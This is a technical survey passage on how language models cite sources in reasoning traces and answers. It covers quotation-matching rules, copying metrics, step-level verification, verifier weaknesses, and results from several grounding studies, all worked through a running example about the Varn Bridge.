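The result of a calculation needs no source, but a reader can't repeat the calculation without knowing where the numbers came from. If earlier steps have already cited the numbers, pointing to those steps is enough.

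Claims that something is missing from the sources need checking, even though no passage can be quoted to support them. In another GRACE trace, the model wrote that the references didn't say when the Circus Maximus was built, although one of them did. The annotators called this kind of error "evidence neglect". Zhang and colleagues also reward a model for stating that its search results don't address what it searched for. A useful statement of this kind names the documents it covers, for example "Documents 1 to 3 do not give Holm's place of birth", so that a verifier can search them for the missing fact.

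### Uncited sentences in agents' reports

A missing citation can mean that a sentence needs none or that the system failed to provide one. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had to tell these apart in "deep research" systems, where several language-model agents search the web, pass notes to one another and write a long report. They adapted a six-way classification from *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for such reports:

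- A: the sentence contains a citation.
- B: its citation is elsewhere in the same section or paragraph.
- C: its citation is in an earlier section or paragraph.
- D: it is a recap or describes the structure of the report.
- E: it needs no citation, because it is common knowledge, an opinion or a description of method, for example.
- F: it makes a specific claim, and the text gives no identifiable source.

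Sentences in classes E and F both lack a citation, so the prompt separates them by how specific they are. A sentence with a statistic, a named dataset or a particular result probably belongs in A, B, C or F. Classes B and C are also useful for reasoning traces, because they let a step rely on a citation the model has already given.

The study uses two prompts with conflicting rules about conclusions. Under the classification prompt, a report's conclusions count as specific claims and do not belong in class E. A separate prompt, used to decide whether a sentence needs a citation at all, exempts conclusions and inferences based on earlier information. "So Holm was 41" would therefore need evidence only under the first prompt. If the step names its premises, a reader can trace the evidence under either rule.

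Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Among sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. They traced each error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report. Almost half of the orchestrator's errors were sentences that used cited notes but dropped the citation. Another 30% were claims that its notes didn't fully support.

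Graduate students checked the tracing method by labeling 50 sentences from AI-Q reports. They used a different set of six labels: no citation needed, no problem, and four kinds of error. Pairs of students agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.71). The automatic method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, so the error counts are approximate.

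The researchers then added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it not to use information without citations. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and the quality of the reports didn't change. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so chance could explain part of the gain.

Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Other citation errors, such as citing only some of the necessary sources, therefore rose from about 22% to 47%. These figures are shares of errors rather than counts, but they suggest that some sentences that previously had no citation now have one that doesn't fully support them.

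### A procedure for reasoning traces

The following procedure combines REVEAL's types with the parts of the prompt rules that work:

1. Leave out steps that don't help to answer the question.
2. If a step contains both a new fact and an inference, split it.
3. Give each new fact its origin. Cite the document if the fact comes from one, and write "from the question" if the user supplied it. If it comes from neither and the answer depends on it, label it as background knowledge.
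4. For each inference, name the earlier steps it rests on and add no document citation.
5. For each claim that something is missing, name the documents that the claim covers.

Applied to the Varn Bridge, this gives:

> 1. The bridge opened in May 1931 (Document 1).
> 2. Ada Holm designed it (Document 1).
> 3. Holm was born in August 1889 (Document 2).
> 4. So Holm was 41 when the bridge opened (from steps 1 and 3).

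Steps 1 to 3 are attribution steps and need a source. Step 4 is a logical step and needs its premises. The question asks about "the designer", and only step 2 connects Holm to that description, so step 2 needs a source even though it isn't used to calculate Holm's age.

Naming the premises also makes errors easier to locate. If the model wrote 42 in step 4, a verifier would see that both dates match the documents and that the model ignored the months when subtracting. If step 4 cited Documents 1 and 2 directly, the verifier would first have to work out which facts the model had taken from them.

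The final answer should still cite the documents that support the premises, because a user who can't see the reasoning trace can't follow a reference to "step 3".

### Citing too much and too little

An answer can cite details that don't need a source and still leave its main claim uncited. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer had two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", the only thing the user had asked about.

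The usual signs of too much citing are citations on facts from the question, the same list of documents after every step, and document citations on pure inferences. These extra citations clutter the text and can distort evaluation. Wallat and colleagues point out that common metrics average over all the citations in an answer, so many trivial ones can outweigh the one that matters. Xu and colleagues found a related problem in an earlier metric, which gave full marks to every sentence that needed no citation, so long answers with a lot of filler could score well.

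Too little citing shows up first in specific details, such as an unsourced number or date that the answer depends on. A nearby citation can hide the gap. In one AI-Q run, an agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release supported the $1 billion figure but didn't contain the percentage. Across the models and datasets that Xu and colleagues tested, longer answers tended to have a larger share of uncited sentences (a correlation of 0.68), although some of those sentences will have needed no citation.

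A developer can test for both problems by sorting the steps in a few dozen traces by type, then separately counting the new facts without a source and the inferences with a document citation. A developer who checked only the total number of citations would miss the problem in an answer like the one about Gabby, which has five citations but none where the user needs one.

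## Choosing what to restate and how much

When a reasoning step needs a source, the model can give a document identifier, quote the source or paraphrase it. This choice determines how much a program can check without help from a person or another model.

| Form | Example | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Holm's birth date is in Document 2. | Document 2 is in the context |
| Quotation | "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" (Document 2) | Document 2 contains these exact words |
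| Paraphrase | Holm's date of birth is August 1889 (Document 2). | Document 2 contains the name, month and year |

Models rarely get a short identifier wrong. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of long answers to veterinary questions, at most 2% of any model's citations named a source that didn't exist. Web addresses seem to be harder. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models on about 500 questions from users of an internal company assistant. With ordinary citation prompts, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger one's cited an address that the search hadn't returned. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but labels like "Document 2" are the safer choice.

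A paraphrase can replace a pronoun with a name or shorten a clumsy sentence, but checking it requires judging whether it keeps the source's meaning. "Holm died in August 1889" would pass the simple check in the table because it has the right name, month and year. If the wording matters, the model can quote the source and then interpret it.

### What a matching quotation proves

An exact string match proves that the quoted words are in the source. In *VetScore*, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's.

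A quotation that an exact search fails to find isn't necessarily invented. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, uses a judge model that must quote the offending words whenever it finds that an answer breaks a prohibition. An exact search of the answers found only 62% of the judge's 1,343 quotations. Of the others, 288 differed only in formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85, or about 6% of the total, didn't occur in the answer.

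A checker should therefore ignore harmless differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ignores differences in capital letters, spacing, list bullets and the style of dashes and quotation marks. It also accepts an ellipsis if the pieces around it appear in the source in the same order. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) has similar rules for court opinions. An ellipsis may only replace text between the quoted parts. The search skips a word altered with brackets, such as "[W]here", but every other visible word has to match.

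Looser matching can let errors through. EvidenT, the system from Kabra and colleagues, has a model extract passages, checks them with a program, and then has a model write the answer from the passages that survive. For an extracted passage p and its source d, the program computes

overlap(p, d) = (five-word runs in p that also occur in d) / (all five-word runs in p)

If the overlap is above 0.7, the program keeps the passage. If the overlap is lower but not zero, the program trims the passage to the matching part. If the overlap is zero, the program looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the citation or drops the passage.

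This removed every citation to an address outside the search results. For the larger model, the share of answers citing at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient rose from 73% to 93%. But an overlap threshold of 0.7 can miss a wrong date. A 30-word passage has 26 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle, such as 1889 to 1899, breaks only five of them, so the passage still passes with 81% overlap. Numbers and names need an exact check even if the rest of the matching is loose.

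Even a perfect match doesn't show that a quotation is relevant or that the model read it correctly. "Designed by Ada Holm … in May 1931" passes the ellipsis rule, because both pieces are in Document 1 in that order, but it wrongly suggests that she designed the bridge in that month. Similarly, Yeginbergen and colleagues found that citations fitted their claims less well when software enforced verbatim quotations.

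String matching is still worth doing first, because model judges miss errors that it would catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed legal citations to point to a different page of the same case, and GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these errors. Most of the altered examples included a quotation. In 92% of the quotation examples that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. GPT-5 had accepted pages on the right topic without checking for the quoted words.

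### How much of the sentence to quote

The Varn Bridge documents show what a quotation can lose when it is too short.

| Quoted text | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|
| "1931" and "1889" | Whether the answer is 41 or 42, and what happened in either year |
| "opened in May 1931" and "born in August 1889" | What opened, and who was born |
| "The Varn Bridge … opened in May 1931" and "Ada Holm was born in August 1889" | Whether Holm designed the bridge |
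| Both sentences in full | Nothing the question requires |

The months are enough to determine the age, but "opened in May 1931" doesn't identify the structure, and the ferry terminal in Document 3 also has an opening date. The model could add the subject itself and write that the Varn Bridge "opened in May 1931". The reader would then have to trust the model about which structure the quotation describes, when the quotation should help the reader catch a mistake about that.

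Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this trade-off into rules for annotators:

- Cite readable fragments, not isolated words.
- Leave out parts of the sentence that don't help to verify the answer.
- If the sentence doesn't name its subject, add the nearest earlier clause that does.
- If the answer combines several facts, cite a fragment for each.

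In their example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then lists threats to "the reef". The annotators cite the opening words, drop the threats and add an earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. A citation to the whole sentence would be too long and still wouldn't identify the reef. In *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions with passages from research papers, one prompt similarly instructs the model to include any earlier sentence that introduces the topic.

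Chen and colleagues annotated 800 examples. In 15% of them, one whole sentence was the right citation. In 35%, a whole sentence would have included irrelevant text, and the remaining 50% needed several fragments. The researchers chose the examples to cover all three situations, so these aren't natural rates. They then trained small models on human annotations and on machine-written examples that a separately trained model had filtered for quality. The score is F1 on the words shared with the annotators' citation:

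| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 65 |

A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite whole sentences scored 53. That comparison favors the new method, because the annotations follow its rules. Word overlap is also a weak test of whether a quotation is sufficient. If the model left "May" out of the 11-word sentence in Document 1, it would still score 95%, although the quotation would no longer be enough to determine Holm's age.

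Shorter units can also make it harder for a model to cite well. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four models to cite chunk numbers. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation F1 was highest with chunks of four or eight sentences in 12 of 16 comparisons, and never highest with single sentences. When Llama-3.3-70B's statements cited four to seven sentences, F1 was 51 with single-sentence chunks and 69 with four-sentence chunks. Using the best chunk size for citations changed answer accuracy by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

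Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which favors larger chunks by counting a chunk as relevant if any part of it is. The researchers reply that recall, which doesn't have this bias, usually fell with the largest chunks. That shows that very large chunks are worse, but the scoring could still unfairly penalize single sentences. The researchers have stronger evidence from statements citing 8 to 15 sentences, where models restricted to single sentences cited about nine scattered ones, of which only 30% to 39% were relevant.

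These results don't contradict the rules from Chen and colleagues, because choosing a chunk number and copying a phrase are different tasks. A system could number paragraphs so the model only has to find the right area. It could then ask for a quotation from the chosen paragraph.

### Quotations in clinical answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how well current models can back their claims with quotations. They had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a section identifier and a short verbatim quotation after each claim. A program checked the quotations, and a model then judged whether they supported every point of the claim. This judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% of 70 cases and with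 another on 89%.

The study covered fourteen models from six companies. The table shows eight of them. The last three columns are shares of all the claims each model made.

| Model | Quotations that match | Claims with a citation | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 100% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
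| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2% | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Eleven of the fourteen models gave a matching quotation for at least 90% of their claims. The other three were smaller models, and their coverage was lower partly because of where they placed their citations. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end, and its coverage rose from 50% to 86% when each citation could count for up to five preceding claims.

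Copying a source accurately was much easier than copying enough of it to support a claim. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 matched its source, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. For every model, most of the shortfall came from details in the claim that were missing from the quotation. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the timing.

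The missing evidence was usually available. Another model searched the sections and found matching text for 87% to 98% of the claims with this problem. Adding those claims would raise the total for Opus 5 to 85%. Longer sentences were harder to support, but length explains only part of the difference between models. Among claims under 25 words with a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

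The instruction to keep quotations short was probably part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a request for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". Quotations became 27% longer overall, and the share of quoted claims with full support rose by 11 percentage points on average. For Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37% to 54%, although two repeat runs with the original prompt reached 43%. For GPT-4.1-mini, that share fell from 13% to 8%.

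These quotations were in the answers, so the study doesn't show how well models quote inside a reasoning trace. Its conditions were also favorable, because the researchers wrote every question from a guideline section that could answer it. The revised instruction is still a better starting point for a trace than asking for short quotations. The trace also needs to mark where each quotation begins and ends so that a program can check it, as ReFact does with evidence tags.

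### When copying crowds out reasoning

Longer quotations have a cost in long contexts, where a model can spend much of its trace copying the documents. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measure this with the share of a trace's short word sequences that also appear in the input. For a trace y and a text x,

overlap(y, x) = (runs of n tokens in y that also occur in x) / (all runs of n tokens in y)

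If each word counts as a token, the trace "so Ada Holm was born in August 1889" has six runs of three tokens. All but "so Ada Holm" appear in Document 2, so the overlap is 5/6, or 83%. Fang and colleagues use runs of three tokens to measure copying in general and runs of ten to detect deliberate transcription.

They tested seven models on GSM-Infinite, a set of arithmetic problems whose relevant facts are scattered through long filler text. All seven copied more as the context grew. From 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of context, the three-token overlap rose from 42% to 71% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least.

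Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 55% to 64% when the ten-token overlap was below 0.4. At higher overlaps, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The drop also appeared among problems with the same number of reasoning steps, so harder problems don't explain it.

The same breakdown does not support eliminating copying. At six of the seven difficulty levels, accuracy was higher when overlap was 0.2 to 0.4 than when it was below 0.2, although most of the low-overlap groups had only 10 to 21 traces.

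What the model copied also mattered. GSM-Infinite problems are generated by a program, so the researchers knew which sentences were *key evidence*, needed for the answer, and which were distracting text. They divided each trace's overlap with the key evidence by its overlap with the distracting text. This ratio was higher in DeepSeek-V3.2's correct traces than in its incorrect ones, because the correct traces copied more key evidence and less distracting text. Five of the six other models also had higher ratios when they were right. The exception, Claude Opus 4.5, copied too little for the ratio to be very informative.

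A correlation like this can't show that copying causes errors. A model that can't find the relevant facts may copy more because it is lost, and some of the worst traces ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Fang and colleagues therefore also changed the copying through training. Their method, GEAR, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many traces and training favors the ones that earn a higher reward:

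reward = C + 0.1 × overlap(trace, key evidence) − 0.3 × overlap(trace, distracting text)

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Both overlaps use runs of three tokens, and runs that occur in both kinds of text don't count towards the penalty. A correct trace with 30% overlap with key evidence and 10% with distracting text earns 1 + 0.03 − 0.03 = 1. If its overlap with distracting text were 50%, it would earn 0.88. A correct trace always earns more than a wrong one, since it earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1.

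The reward requires training data with the key evidence already marked. For 2,000 of the 3,200 training problems, the programs that generated the problems also marked the evidence. For the rest, the researchers picked one to three chunks of a web document and had a model write a question answerable from those chunks.

They trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on five other benchmarks. These are the average scores with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens:

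| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | With key-evidence reward | With reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

Rewarding overlap with key evidence made all three models worse unless the penalty was there too. On one benchmark, the reward alone lengthened the 35B model's traces from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens while the overlap with the input stayed at about 36%, so the model was copying about twice as much text. With both the reward and the penalty, the traces shrank to 2,066 tokens and the overlap to 27%. The penalty alone also lowered performance. In a test of the 9B model on shorter contexts, the average was 72.0 with only the penalty, 78.5 with neither and 81.3 with both.

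These results are stronger than the correlation, but the reward only counts matching words. It gives no credit for an accurate paraphrase and doesn't measure whether the model understood what it copied.

### Does more quotation mean better grounding?

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that models hallucinate less when they copy more text from the context. They compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more made fewer claims the context didn't support. They then trained models to prefer answers with a lot of copied text. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows documents that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method.

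Copying alone may not explain this gain. Where the researchers knew the correct answer, they attached it to the best copied response and attached wrong answers to the others. The model was therefore also learning which conclusion to draw from the text.

The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest. Long and colleagues measured copying in answers, and two of their three prompting methods start by selecting the sentences relevant to the question. Fang and colleagues studied traces over much longer inputs, where the model had to find the relevant sentences itself. More copying seems to help when the text is relevant and hurt when the model copies indiscriminately.

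The total amount of quoted text is therefore a poor target for a prompt or a reward. If the key evidence for each test question is marked, a developer can measure the two kinds of overlap separately. If it isn't, a sensible check is to read the longest traces and look for quotations that no later step uses.

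## Checking that the cited text is enough for each inference

A reasoning step can quote its sources accurately and still cite too little text or draw the wrong conclusion. A step-level check tests for both problems. A step passes if its conclusion follows from the text it cites, combined with earlier steps that passed. The verifier may not use the rest of the context, earlier steps that failed, or background knowledge of the subject.

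The last step of the Varn Bridge example can fail in several ways:

| Conclusion | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holm was 41 | Document 2 | Fails: nothing gives the opening date |
| Holm was 42 | Documents 1 and 2 | Fails: the birthday was still three months away |
| Holm was 31 | Document 1 and an earlier step that misreads 1889 as 1899 | Fails: the earlier step failed |
| Holm was 41 | Documents 1 and 2 | Passes |

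A checker that looked only at the answer would accept 41 with only Document 2 cited, and one that looked only at the quotations would accept 42. The two failures also need different repairs, since a missing premise needs another citation and a bad inference needs new reasoning.

The verifier can still rely on facts that nobody would dispute, such as August coming after May. Any other background fact has to appear in the trace as a premise.

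### What goes wrong in real traces

Pham and colleagues collected traces from ten models for their benchmark, GRACE. Eight were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

The questions came from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain exam questions about the logic of one short passage. The researchers dropped more than half of the logic questions, mainly because their answers depended on something outside the passage.

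To find the types of error, the researchers had a model describe in its own words what was wrong with over 30,000 faulty steps. A program sorted most of the descriptions into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight types. They got the same eight types when they repeated the process with another developer's model.

| Group | Error type | What the source says | What the step says |
|---|---|---|---|
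| Grounding | Groundedness violation | A director made an Italian film (no place of death given) | The director died in Rome |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Grounding | Confusion | The Dutch term is "hogeschool", and Finland has its own | Finland uses "hogeschool" |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | When the Circus Maximus was built | The references don't say |
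| Inference | Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | Several countries formed an alliance against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Inference | Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Inference | Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |

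Groundedness violations made up 46% of the grounding errors. Overreaching claims and wrong argument readings each made up 34% of the inference errors.

GRACE uses the grounding types only for the Wikipedia questions and the inference types only for the logic questions. It also leaves out complex arithmetic. "Holm was 42" is a miscalculation from facts in two documents, so it doesn't fit any of the types well. A developer who adopts these types should make all eight available for every step and add one for calculation errors.

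Two people labeled each of the 437 test traces, which contain 2,044 steps, and a third person settled their disagreements. The labelers agreed well on whether a step was supported (Cohen's kappa was 0.82). The share of unsupported steps was 44.0% on MuSiQue, 49.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 29.4% on LogiQA and 30.8% on ReClor. Among the ten models, it ranged from 16% for Gemma-4-31B to 58% for GPT-4o-mini.

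These rates aren't typical, because the researchers picked traces from a pool of 160,000 on which three model judges had disagreed. The results show that models can write unsupported steps even when the prompt tells them to cite their references and add nothing else. The study had no comparison without that instruction, so it can't establish whether the instruction helped.

The annotators also compared each step with all the references, not just the ones it cited, so they would have accepted "Holm was 41 (Document 2)" because Document 1 was in the context too. The check defined above is stricter and would probably fail more steps.

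About half of the traces with an unsupported step still reached the right answer, sometimes because the model corrected itself. One question gives the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sells a bicycle as sound while "knowing very little about its condition". Qwen3-8B first wrote that the sale fitted the principle, then wrote in the next step that Wilton hadn't known about the defect, and chose the right answer. The first step is unsupported, but the answer doesn't depend on it. If the trace lists the premises of each inference, a verifier can distinguish an abandoned mistake like this from one that undermines the answer.

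### How far to trust the verifier

People can't label every trace, so in practice a model usually does the checking. Pham and colleagues tested how well models find the unsupported steps in GRACE and name the type of error. The scores are F1, averaged over the four datasets:

| Verifier | Finding unsupported steps | Naming the error type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
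| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

The verifiers would probably score higher on ordinary traces. The selection may also have disadvantaged Gemma and Qwen models, because the three original judges came from those families.

Describing the error types in the prompt is an easy way to help models find unsupported steps. Without the descriptions, Gemma-4-31B's score on this task fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7. Judging one step at a time instead of the whole trace raised Qwen's score slightly but lowered Gemma's by ten points.

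A verifier may also supply a missing premise from memory. In *InteGround*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave verifiers a claim with either all or only some of its premises. The verifiers were language models and natural language inference (NLI) models, which are smaller and trained only to judge whether one text implies another. The test data included simple science claims from EntailmentBank and claims from MuSiQue that combine facts from several passages.

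| Verifier | EntailmentBank: accepts complete sets | EntailmentBank: rejects incomplete sets | MuSiQue: accepts complete sets | MuSiQue: rejects incomplete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 34% | 48% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 68% | 31% | 98% |
| NLI model | 87% | 79% | 48% | 95% |

GPT-4o accepted about two thirds of the incomplete sets on EntailmentBank. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps with what they already know. That is plausible, but some of the missing premises were trivial. For example, the official premises for the claim that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer include "A hemisphere of earth is a kind of place", and a reasonable person might accept the claim without that premise. The opposite error was common on MuSiQue, where all three verifiers rejected more than half of the complete sets.

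These language models are old, but the test is easy to repeat with a current one. A developer can take steps that pass, delete one necessary quotation from each and run the verifier again. If a step still passes, the verifier is getting the missing fact from somewhere else.

Verifiers can also miss a plain contradiction. *Cited but Unused* (2026) changed facts in the retrieved passages so that an answer from memory would disagree with them. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 408 claims with citations. The cited passage contained the claimed value for 96.5% of the claims that came from the passages, but for none of the 35 that came from memory.

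An NLI verifier that read the cited passage couldn't tell the two groups apart. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random good claim above a random bad one, was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. On average, it even gave the claims from memory more support (0.33 against 0.21). Searching the passage for the claimed value would have separated the groups almost perfectly.

### Removing the evidence

If a verifier might already know the answer, a developer can hide the cited text and see whether the verifier becomes less confident. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* turns this idea into a redaction check, which uses three probabilities:

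- p₁ is the verifier's confidence that the step follows from the full context.
- p₀ is its confidence after a program replaces the contents of the cited passages with "REDACTED".
- c is the confidence that the model claimed for the step.

The check then compares two quantities, both in bits:

supplied = KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

required = KL(c ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. For two yes/no probabilities a and b, it is

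KL(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a / b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / (1 − b))

A step is overconfident if the evidence supplies fewer bits than its claimed confidence requires. Suppose the verifier's confidence is 0.3 without the cited passages and 0.6 with them, and the model claimed 0.9:

supplied = 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.7) ≈ 0.28 bits

required = 0.9 log₂(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits

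The step fails because the evidence supplies only about a quarter of what it needs.

KL grows as a rises above b, so when p₁ and c are both above p₀, the step passes exactly when p₁ is at least c. Here, comparing bits gives the same result as checking whether 0.6 is at least 0.9, and the redacted score changes the number of bits but not whether the step passes.

The check can therefore pass steps that it should question:

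- **The verifier already knew the answer.** If its confidence is 0.85 without the evidence and 0.95 with it, a claim of 0.9 passes, although the cited text made little difference.
- **The evidence contradicts the step.** KL ignores direction. If the evidence lowers the verifier's confidence from 0.5 to 0.05, it supplies 0.71 bits. A claim of 0.9 requires only 0.53, so the step passes.
- **A citation is missing.** "Holm was 41", citing only Document 2, could pass because the full context also contains Document 1. Redacting Document 2 removes the birth date, so the verifier's confidence drops as it should.

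A safer version would show the verifier only the cited text and the earlier steps that passed, and still require high confidence. The developer can then treat a high score after redaction as a warning that the verifier may be relying on memory.

The paper's tests replaced the model's claimed confidence with a fixed target of 0.75. In one test, Mistral-7B had to recall a value after 2,048 tokens of filler. Its answers were right in 99.5% of the traces that passed the check and 63.7% of those that failed. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 83% and 62%, but only 21% of traces passed. The check picks out more reliable answers, but most of the answers it flagged on QuALITY were also right. The tests compared the check's verdicts with whether the final answer was right, so they don't measure how often the check was right about individual steps.

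Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a cheaper relative of this check. It doesn't ask a verifier for a judgement. Instead, a language model measures how probable each sentence is with and without the source:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log p(token | source) − log p(token | no source)]

A small gap suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the source. On RAGTruth, a set of answers with unsupported parts marked by people, the gap had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75, depending on the scoring model. With the smallest scoring model, the method used about 1/47 as much computation as a language-model judge. The judge and a fact-checking model given the full context were both more accurate. The gap worked worst on short factual answers, which the scoring model may be able to predict without the source. Many reasoning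 steps are also short factual statements, so a large gap isn't enough to pass a step.

### Checking calculations and logic with a program

A program can check some inferences without relying on a model's judgement. *VeryTrace* (2026) has the model label its steps by type and runs the arithmetic in any calculation. For a deduction, it gives a language model only the stated premises, the rule and the conclusion, and asks whether the conclusion follows.

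For Holm's age, the program needs the two dates and a rule that accounts for the months. If string matching has already confirmed that the dates appear in the documents, the whole step needs no model.

Formal logic can cover more kinds of inference. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate each step into a logical formula. A solver then tests whether the formula follows from the statements accepted so far or contradicts them. If it does neither, the model looks for a missing premise in the documents or in common sense, and the solver repeats the test.

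Their example is similar to the Varn Bridge one. Charlie was born in 2005, and the trace includes the step that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes the check. This makes the hidden assumption visible, but the same premise wouldn't settle Holm's age. It shows only that Holm was at most 42, so Holm could have been 41 or 42. The solver would need a rule about months to decide between them.

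Most traces failed this test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the translation, 45% passed on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law. On ProofWriter, 94% of the traces that passed had the right answer, compared with 76% of all traces. The corresponding figures were 84% and 81% on the biomedical questions, and 87% and 80% on tax law. Passing was therefore a stronger sign of a right answer on the logic puzzles than on the biomedical questions.

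The solver can prove only that one formula follows from others. If the model mistranslates a sentence or invents a premise, the proof may be valid but irrelevant. If a proof fails, either the step or the translation may be wrong. The system in *Prove What You Can* (2026) sensibly doesn't count a failed proof as evidence of an error. Its theorem prover tries to derive each conclusion from the cited premises alone, and the system leaves out any step it can't prove. A developer can make the same distinction by recording "unproven" separately from "failed", and can then send unproven steps to a model or a person.

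### When one bad step feeds the next

The conclusion that Holm was 31 follows from the misread birth year, so a verifier that assumes earlier steps are correct will pass it. This is why only steps that have already passed verification can serve as premises.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem using chains of abstract rules. In one example, a step uses a rule from AZ to SG that doesn't exist, and the next step uses a real rule from SG to C6. Given all the earlier steps, a verifier correctly rejected the first step but gave the second a score of 1.00. The researchers' method, ARES, gave both a score of zero.

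Verifiers often have only partial confidence in a step, which a strict pass mark reduces to pass or fail. ARES instead samples many versions of the premises, keeping each earlier step with a probability equal to the verifier's confidence in it. The new step's score is the verifier's average score for it across all versions. Suppose the verifier is 90% confident in the bridge's opening date and 90% confident in Holm's birth date. Both dates appear in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of versions. If Holm's age at the opening follows only when both dates are present, that step scores about 0.81, even though the calculation is certain.

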